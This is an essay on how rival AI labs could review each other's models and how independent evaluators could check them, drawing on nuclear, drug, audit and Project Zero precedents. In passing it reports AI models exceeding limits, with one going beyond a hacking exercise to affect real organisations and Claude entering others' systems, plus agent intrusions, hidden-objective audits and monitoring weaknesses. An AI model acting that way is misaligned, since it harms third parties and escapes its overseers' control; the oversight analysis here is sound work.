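Plants did become more reliable. A typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. Not all of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. The system can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both missed the corrosion for years.

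The utilities were also not really rivals the way AI labs are. When INPO began, most sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators. A bad report on a plant in Pennsylvania would not bring customers to a utility in Georgia, and one utility could show another its best maintenance methods without losing sales. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but recognised that competition and trade secrets would make the model harder for oil companies to copy.

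### How frontier AI compares

The five cases differ in ways that help explain why some judges exaggerated, some were lenient and some were strict.

| Case | Power to block | Would the judge be judged in turn? | Who could check the evidence? | Who stood behind the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler device | None, but customers trusted the committee | No | Any competent engineer | ASME, and later the courts |
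| Generic drugs | None, but a petition could cause delay | Rarely by the same company | FDA scientists | The FDA |
| Envelopes | None, but low ratings could cost a rival the prize | Yes, at the same time | Anyone in the room | Nobody who punished lies |
| Audit firms | None, but a bad opinion could cost clients | Yes, within a few years | Mostly the two firms | An industry-funded board and the SEC |
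| Nuclear plants | None, but the NRC could close a plant | Yes, repeatedly | INPO and the NRC, not the public | The NRC and a shared insurer |

None of these judges could ban a competitor's product. Their judgments mattered because customers or officials acted on them, or because a pay formula used them. A rival AI reviewer would be in the same position, but a delay could do more damage because models go out of date quickly. The 150 days the FDA has to answer a petition are a small part of the life of a successful drug. In roughly that time in 2026, OpenAI went from the limited first release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A false alarm that took as long to resolve could use up most of a model's time at the frontier, so a petition system like the FDA's would be far too slow even if it worked exactly as Congress intended.

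Drug companies and McDonnell & Miller could attack a competitor without expecting the same in return, and both did. The big audit firms expected to be reviewed by one of their peers and never failed each other. AI labs under Musk's plan would look more like the audit firms, since they would review each other repeatedly. But being judged in turn did not protect the students, who had only one round and a prize to win. A lab that badly needed to delay one launch might act as they did. The nuclear utilities also reviewed each other, but they were not lenient, because they had more to lose from each other's accidents than from each other's criticism. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as the industries differ in many other ways.

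Evidence about an unreleased model is harder to check than evidence about a boiler or a pill. The FDA could compare a petition with the generic company's own data, and its scientists had decades of experience with similar drugs. An outsider who doubts a rival's report on an AI model can repeat the test only if the developer grants access. Even making claims easy to check may not be enough to keep reviewers honest. Students in the experiment lied about the number of envelopes in a box that anybody could open, because no one was going to penalize them for a wrong count.

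The largest difference is that the American government has no general power over AI models comparable to the FDA's power to decide whether a generic drug may go on sale or the NRC's power to close a reactor. The export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026 were improvised, not a routine way to settle a dispute between a developer and a reviewer.

AI labs also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear plant operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. The labs share a reputation, but if OpenAI's next model caused billions of dollars of damage, Anthropic, Google and xAI would not automatically have to pay part of the cost, even if their reviewers had found the danger and kept quiet.

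## Disclosure and procedure rules for rival reviewers

A drug company that petitions the FDA against a competitor must certify that it has included the unfavourable data it knows of. Labs that reviewed each other's models would have no such duty unless they or a government created one. Rules could cover what a reviewer publishes and how it tests, and a dispute in October 2026 shows why outsiders would need both kinds.

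### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. It was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for security flaws. The agents got in through other companies' sales, HR and administrative software, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

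Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached customers' conversations or model weights. Cathedral's draft report called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post story. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

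Cathedral builds cyber tools for the American military (Constantin, 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*), and a frightening report helps sell such tools. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after the story broke, so it had reason to make the intrusion sound minor.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the suppliers' tools (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). If so, the claim "in under 12 hours" is accurate but leaves out a failed test that would make the story less alarming.

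The Post asked Alex Stamos to read the draft. He is the chief information security officer of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent and so also competes with Anthropic. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said the risk from outside software was common. He could not tell from the report whether Cathedral had left anything out. Somebody would have to compare Cathedral's logs with Anthropic's to find out.

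Meanwhile, the draft had circulated inside the government, and a senior official told the Post that it had raised national-security concerns. A rival lab's warning could also reach officials before anyone checks it.

### Where the rules come from

In the table, "borrowed" marks a rule from another field that does not appear in the published plans for rival review.

| Rule | Mainly guards against | Origin |
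|---|---|---|
| Publish methods, transcripts and failed tests | Selective reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods in 2025; the stricter version is borrowed from medicine |
| Declare interests | Hidden motives | Borrowed from engineering standards and drug law |
| Developer's right of reply | Over-reporting and honest mistakes | SecureBio showed OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| Publish both labs' reports together | Retaliation | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
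| Confidential annex | Secrecy as an excuse for leaving things out | Borrowed from the courts |
| Fix the tests in advance | Choosing tests to suit the result | Borrowed from medicine |
| Shared test harness | Rigged or faulty tests | Musk; Felstead |
| Full logs | Hidden tests | Musk, as a protection against copying |
| Several reviewers | One biased report | Musk |
| Reviewers drawn by lot | Hand-picked reviewers and traded favours | Borrowed from the courts and from Miller and colleagues' work on ratings |
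| Common severity scale | Vague alarms and mild wording | Borrowed from software security |
| Fixed publication date | Bargaining over the report | Borrowed from Google's Project Zero |

### What a reviewer would publish

Failed tests can stay hidden when nobody has to publish them, as happened with antidepressant trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 such trials registered with the FDA to the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that almost every trial had succeeded.

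A reviewer that had to publish every test could not show three alarming results and hide the other 37. Readers of the transcripts could also catch grading errors like those OpenAI found in its jailbreak test. But few people would read them all, since one part of Anthropic's 2025 exercise produced about 5,000 turns of conversation for each model. A dishonest reviewer could hide an awkward result in that much text. It could also try out its tests informally and record only those that gave the results it wanted.

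A declaration of interests would list the reviewer's shares in the developer, its contracts with it and any launch of its own that a delay would help. Google, for instance, would have to disclose its stake in Anthropic. A government could then judge whether the report was more likely to exaggerate the dangers or understate them. But upcoming launches are commercial secrets, and a lab could evade the rule by describing its plans vaguely.

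Declaring an interest does not necessarily make people more honest. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to reveal this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for the increase.

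The developer's right of reply would mainly prevent false alarms and honest mistakes, and would do nothing about a false all-clear. For example, a developer that saw the draft could point out that the model had failed a test only because the test harness did not suit it. Allowing a reply takes time and gives the two labs an opportunity to bargain over the wording. Publishing the draft beside the final version would reveal any finding that the reviewer had softened, but the labs could still make a deal before anyone wrote a draft.

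Publishing two labs' reports together, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, would be harder before release. If one lab planned to launch in March and the other in May, the report on the March model would have to wait until two months after its launch. An urgent warning should not wait that long. The labs could also agree in advance to go easy on each other, and publishing on the same date would not reveal the agreement.

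### What has to stay secret

Publishing full test transcripts would show criminals how to repeat any successful jailbreak, and biology transcripts may contain dangerous instructions. The transcripts could also reveal the developer's unreleased features to every other lab, and reveal the reviewer's private tests to developers who want to train their models to pass them.

As a compromise, the reviewer could publish its conclusions and put the sensitive evidence in a confidential annex for a few named readers, such as government specialists. American courts do something similar in trade-secret cases, where a judge can let a company's outside lawyers and experts, but not its employees, see a competitor's documents. In a rival review, however, the rival lab's own employees would write the annex, so it would protect the developer's secrets from others but not from the reviewer.

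Either lab could abuse the confidential annex by classing an embarrassing result as a trade secret. To limit this, someone outside both labs could decide what belongs in the annex, and the public report could state how many findings it contains and how serious each one is. The reviewer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. Anyone who saw the annex later could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it since the hash was published, but not that it was complete to begin with.

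### Fixing and recording the tests

Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A rival reviewer could likewise file a list of its tests, and the results that would count as dangerous, before getting access to the model. This would stop it from running several sets of cybersecurity challenges and reporting only the set that suited it.

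The drawback of registering tests in advance is that good testers follow up what they find. SecureBio's virologists questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand, and nobody could have written out all their questions beforehand. The rule could allow extra tests as long as the reviewer labelled them as such. A reviewer could still plan a weak set of tests from the start. It could also try its tests on the developer's previous model, which is already public, and register those most likely to make the new model look bad.

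A shared test harness would make a doctored score easier to spot, because other labs could run the same test. Felstead suggests that labs jointly develop standard tests to avoid any single lab's blind spots. But a fault in the shared harness would affect every review, and developers could tune their models to the harness, as they might with Musk's open-source tools. Reviewers could partly avoid these problems by adding private tests, but that would bring back some of the discretion the shared harness was meant to remove.

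Full logs would help to enforce most of the other rules. The model would run on the developer's computers, so both labs could keep a record of every request. The developer could then show which tests an alarming report had left out. But the developer would not object to omissions in its favour, so a third party would also need a copy of the logs. Even a complete log would not record the tests that the reviewer's staff considered but decided not to run.

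### Scores, medians and lots

Software security has a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Scorers answer set questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker first needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. With a similar scale for AI, a reviewer could not simply call a finding "extremely concerning" or "minor". For SecureBio's 2.1% refusal rate, the reviewer might have to give one score for the model without its filters and another for the public product. A biased reviewer could still skew its answers, and a formula based on known dangers might score a new one badly.

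A common scale also allows several reviewers' scores to be combined. Suppose five labs review a model and would honestly rate its danger at 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The average is 4.2 and the median, the middle score, is 4. If a lab whose honest rating is 5 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.2 but the median stays at 4.

| Reported scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 (all honest) | 4.2 | 4 |
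| 3, 4, 4, 5, 10 (one exaggerates) | 5.2 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 4, 10, 10 (two exaggerate) | 6.2 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 10, 10, 10 (three exaggerate) | 7.4 | 10 |

Any two liars can move the median to 5 at most, because it must stay within the range of the honest scores. Three liars can set it to any score, and the median then does worse than the average. Three lenient labs could also pull it down to 0.

Banks did something like this with LIBOR, an interest rate that once helped set the cost of loans around the world. Each bank on a panel reported the rate it would pay to borrow, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. This offered some protection against a single extreme report, but traders at several banks colluded to submit false figures.

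Choosing reviewers at random makes it harder to arrange a majority. If nine labs were eligible and three of them wanted a delay, a random panel of five would include all three only about 12% of the time. With four such labs, the chance that at least three would be on the panel rises to 36%. Random selection also makes it harder to trade favours, since a lab does not know who will review its next model. But fewer than nine labs may be able to do the work, and if only five are eligible, they will all be on every panel. A lab could also avoid unwanted reviews by saying it was too busy.

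A median is suitable only for opinions about severity. If one reviewer shows that a model can break out of its sandbox, four others who never found the way should not be able to outvote that reviewer. Adding reviewers also takes more staff time and gives more competitors early access to the model.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Since 2014, Google's Project Zero team has been finding and publishing security flaws in products from Apple, Microsoft and others, as well as Google's own. Google could gain by embarrassing its competitors, so the team's rules are a useful test case for limiting a reviewer's discretion.

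Project Zero's main rule is to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the company responsible for the software, whether or not the company has fixed it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that this deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team used to allow 30 more days for users to install a fix, but attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. The few remaining exceptions include flaws that attackers are already exploiting and rare cases such as the Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws.

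Under a fixed deadline, the team cannot offer Microsoft more time in return for a favour, or hold back a reported Windows flaw until Google has something to launch. The two sides also cannot argue about the date. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to contact a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw had been fixed, and that whether a flaw has been fixed will no longer affect publication. Severity doesn't affect publication either, because attackers are as likely to discover a minor flaw as a serious one.

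The team has also made it harder to hide a finding. In July 2025 it began announcing the vendor, product and deadline expiry date for each report within about a week of making it, according to Willis (2025). If the details never appeared, outsiders would know to ask why. This doesn't help if a researcher never reports a flaw, and the team still chooses which products to examine.

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Google's Project Zero team publishes the flaw with an assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero (2019, since updated) says that it treats Google's products like anyone else's and that few other Google employees can normally see its reports before publication. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the team's deadline. When the team's members previously let vendors set the date, many fixes took over six months. The team made this comparison itself, and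 vendors may also have become faster for other reasons.

Google does well in the figures for individual vendors, which the team's Ryan Schoen published in 2022 for flaws reported from 2019 to 2021.

| Vendor | Flaws | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |

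The volunteers and companies that maintain Linux were even faster, and anyone can check the dates in the team's public records, so there is less reason to suspect favouritism.

Microsoft objected to the deadline in January 2015, after Project Zero ignored its request to wait and published a Windows flaw two days before the planned fix. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. The next month Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Vendors used the grace period for 238 of the next 1,927 flaws, but Silvanovich's policy abolishes it.

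Google still has some discretion over disclosure deadlines, and had extended 10 of 2,103 by July 2025. Four of the extensions concerned Samsung modems that Google also used in its Pixel phones. Attackers could have taken over the modems through the internet, which was a good reason to delay disclosure, but a competitor might wonder whether Google would have waited as long for a part it did not use.

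At least one frontier lab now accepts similar deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45. It will negotiate the timing for critical infrastructure and some other hard cases, so it keeps more discretion than Project Zero.

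A rival reviewer could promise to publish its report two weeks after the developer saw the draft, whether or not the two agreed. This would limit bargaining and delay. But some software vendors warned Google that a very tight deadline could lead them to prioritize its reports over more serious ones, or to give up on meeting the deadline, and AI developers might react similarly. Outsiders can also verify a published software flaw much more easily than a finding about an unreleased model.

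### Antitrust limits

Many of these rules require competitors to exchange information, and some might lead them to delay a product together. American courts treat price-fixing and similar agreements as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably judge a shared test harness by the rule of reason too.

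An agreement to delay is riskier, since a court could treat it as a restriction of output. A developer could safely decide on its own to postpone its launch after a critical report, but five labs might break the law by signing a contract under which a median score of 7 stops a launch. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025.

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and it limits damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress could amend it to allow pauses after specific safety triggers, with a time limit and outside review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law's exemption for companies that share information about cyber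 threats.

Regulators could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and new ones could explicitly protect safety research. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they start, though Felstead considers this more burdensome.

A broad exemption would make it easier for labs to trade lenient reports, or to agree on a delay that suited the slower ones, because they could lawfully discuss each other's unreleased models in private. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting only those reviews whose logs and draft reports also go to the government.

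## Independent checks on a rival's findings

Many of the rules for rival reviewers need an independent outsider to enforce them, for example by keeping a copy of the test logs or deciding what belongs in a confidential annex. That outsider could also repeat a test when a developer disputes a rival's finding. Or it could do the whole review, so that no rival had to see the model. Congress made a similar change when it replaced audit firms' reviews of each other with a public inspector.

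### How a dispute would run

Suppose Lab A reports that Lab B's unreleased model attacks real computer systems during exercises, and Lab B denies it. Lab A would first have to make its claim specific enough to test.

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise it had set Anthropic's Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's cyber safeguards were off. A second team could test a claim with that much detail, but not a general warning that a rival's model was reckless.

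Lab A would then give the evaluator its test harness, prompts, settings and the transcripts of every run, including those in which nothing happened. Lab B would provide its own log of Lab A's runs. If Lab A reported 43 runs and Lab B had logged 200, the evaluator would have found a problem before running any tests.

The evaluator would next repeat Lab A's test unchanged, then vary the details to see whether the result depended on a faulty tool or an odd prompt. Lab B could quietly fix the model between the two tests and make an accurate warning look false, so the evaluator should have a cryptographic hash of the model's weights from the day Lab A began, to confirm that it is testing the same model.

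The number of runs also matters. If a model misbehaves at the rate the institute saw, about 21%, a second team has less than a 1% chance of seeing nothing in 20 runs, so a blank result would count heavily against the claim. If the model misbehaves in only 5% of runs, that chance rises to about 36%, and the team would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. An evaluator that stopped early could wrongly rule against a lab that had honestly reported a rare behaviour.

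Some tests are too dangerous to repeat because they would expose real people to an unrestrained model. Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 transcripts instead, and published its analysis in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. Reviewers can use transcripts to establish what a model did, but not how often it would do it again.

The independent evaluator should rule on the facts separately from their severity. It might confirm the behaviour, fail to reproduce it, or find that it happened only with the safeguards off and that the reviewing lab had left this out. Failing to reproduce a result does not show that the reviewing lab over-reported, because its sample may have been unrepresentative by chance. To show over-reporting, the evaluator would have to find that the lab's own records contradicted its report.

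If the evaluator confirmed the finding, Lab B would have to repair the model and submit it for another test. If the evaluator rejected the finding, it would publish the ruling, and officials would take Lab A's next alarm less seriously. But in the earlier example a rival gained $50 million for each week of delay, so if a ten-day check held up the launch, the rival would gain about $71 million even if the evaluator rejected the finding. Lab B could be allowed to launch during the check unless the alleged danger was catastrophic or the launch was irreversible, as it is with open weights.

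### Checking clean reports

Since nobody is likely to dispute a clean report, an evaluator could re-test a random sample of the models that rivals have cleared. Rivals should not know which of their reviews the evaluator will check, and the evaluator's testers should not know what the rivals concluded.

Suppose the evaluator checks one clean report in four and, when there is a serious flaw, finds it 60% of the time. A hidden flaw would have a 15% chance of being found, up from the 2% assumed earlier. The penalty needed to deter a lab from hiding a danger for a gain of $200 million would fall from $10 billion to about $1.3 billion. That is still a very large fine, and the evaluator would have to search the rival's logs to learn whether the rival had hidden the flaw or missed it.

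Planted flaws would give clearer evidence. A developer could secretly supply a version of its model with a known fault, and the evaluator could see whether the rival reported it. An honest reviewer that finds 60% of serious flaws would find two or fewer of ten planted flaws only about 1% of the time. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test for research, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could use the model only through an API, as would Musk's reviewers.

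Preparing for outside scrutiny can also lead a lab to find incidents it might otherwise have missed. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems. In August its staff were gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

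### Who could do the checking now

The AI Security Institute has the skill to judge a dispute about hacking, but it relies on developers for access to their models. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earlier in the year, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it could not verify that the final version's safeguards worked. A developer that expected to lose a dispute could likewise refuse to submit its model or provide only an unfinished version.

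The American centre, CAISI, can call on the NSA's specialists and has agreements with several labs, but the administration told it to pause its public reports. A private ruling might be enough for a government deciding whether to act, but it would not help a developer whose customers had heard a rival's accusation.

METR, which works mainly on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, already deals with several competitors at once. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot study of the dangers from AI agents inside their own companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). A dispute about biological risks would suit SecureBio better, and one about scheming might go to Apollo Research. No single evaluator covers every danger that a rival might report, so someone other than a developer should choose the evaluator for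 each case.

### What METR established at Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best recent evidence of what an outsider can do with deep access. METR compared Anthropic's claims about itself with the company's evidence, and checking a rival's accusations would be similar work.

Anthropic's February risk report included a survey of its staff about whether the model could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the sample was too small to show much. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

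In October METR staff examined a section of Anthropic's August report on whether its models might secretly work against people. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's document, so they could judge the argument but not look for facts Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

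The most ambitious assessment came out on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

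METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave a milder impression than its evidence did. A rival reviewer could under-report in the same way, and only someone who had seen the private figures would know.

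The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

An outsider can also give weak evidence its proper weight. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can set up experiments much faster without the company's models improving at anything like that rate. A rival that wanted to alarm a government could have quoted the figure without that caveat.

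### What redaction prevents

METR kept control of its conclusions in November, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and list the missing kinds of evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back.

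Readers can still check part of the work. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions. The redacted evidence helped METR settle on about two, though its team was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot tell how much that evidence should count.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic in late November about the redactions in the public version of the report. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

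Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other AI developers go faster. That may well be true, and it is also an argument against rival review. Anthropic let METR read evidence that it would never knowingly show to OpenAI or xAI, so a rival could not have done this assessment. When a danger shows up more in a lab's internal records than in its model's answers, an independent evaluator is the only realistic outside reviewer.

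Besides redaction, METR's work was limited by Anthropic's decision, midway through, to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company can say whether the result would have embarrassed it. In a dispute between labs, the evaluator would need the right to finish any check it had started, or at least to treat a lab's refusal as evidence against that lab.

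### Who checks the evaluator

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. METR says that donations fund it and that AI companies provide access and free use of their models. It disclosed that one member of the team had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

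Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's ties to AI companies disqualify it. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly, but Anthropic can still refuse it access.

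Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too lenient with the company. She also doubts that there is much to verify yet, since the labs' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. METR's November report shows that her remedy fails when a company will not release the evidence.

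The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness in its AEF-1 standard. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A review that relies on one document from the company, as METR's October review did, belongs near the bottom of that scale. A dispute between two labs needs a level nearer the top because each lab has a motive to mislead.

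Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The company is working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture is an odd fit for these criteria, since it announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and sells services built on Claude. It might do the work honestly, but by ordinary auditing standards it has a stake in the result.

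### Plans for a permanent system

The existing evaluators work by invitation. The plans for something more permanent differ mainly in how much power they would take from the developer.

| Plan | Who would pay | Who would choose the evaluators | Who would see the model | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | The body | Its testers | Nobody, without a federal mandate |
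| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Varies; METR takes no fee | The developer | Evaluators with employee-like access | The developer |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | It would certify auditors | Not announced | Not announced |
| White House Accord | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | Outside auditors or evaluators | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Presumably the government | The government | Government evaluators inside the labs | The government |

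In July, Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times reported that he expected industry to provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight too. They decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement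 powers remained undefined. In late September the labs hoped to launch it by early 2027.

The comparison with FINRA is much weaker without government backing. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Without that backing, an AI lab could leave the new authority if it disliked a ruling.

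An industry-run authority could also favour its founders. It might require tests that a large lab can afford and a small one cannot, or write rules that no open-weight developer could follow for withdrawing a dangerous model. Gomez of Cohere has accused the biggest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The founders could also protect each other by certifying lenient auditors or defining incidents so narrowly that few of their own would count. Outside directors, published standards and a right of appeal to a government would help. The boiler-code case suggests that the authority should also bar a member's staff from ruling on a competitor.

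Amodei's September proposal is further along. He wanted every frontier lab to host evaluators who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. In October Anthropic began giving METR's team the access he had promised. Anthropic also signed the September White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Both arrangements are voluntary, and an evaluator who found something alarming could publish it but could not block the model's release.

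The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might make a lab more willing to listen to a rival's warning. But in early December the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

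### Whether rivals should keep a part

Capacity is the best reason to involve competitors even if independent evaluators can do the job. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company, while Musk would allow one or two weeks for a review. A rival lab already has a testing harness, thousands of chips and engineers who have spent years finding flaws in similar models.

The industry funding Hassabis proposes could pay for some of the experts and computing power an evaluator needs. Labs could also lend staff, as nuclear utilities do for inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But people who expect to return to a lab, or hope to join one, may not want to offend it. Requiring an evaluator's staff to wait before taking a job at a company they had judged would reduce that problem, but it would also make the evaluator's jobs harder to fill.

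Rivals could instead contribute tests without having access to the model. Each lab would send the evaluator the tests it thought most likely to expose a flaw, and the evaluator would run them and write the report. A competitor that wanted to embarrass the developer would still have a useful incentive to send its hardest tests, but it would not see the new model early, choose which results to publish or bargain over the wording. It could still withhold a test that would expose a flaw its own model shared. It also could not follow up a strange answer by hand, as SecureBio's virologists do, so the evaluator would need its own staff who could do that well.
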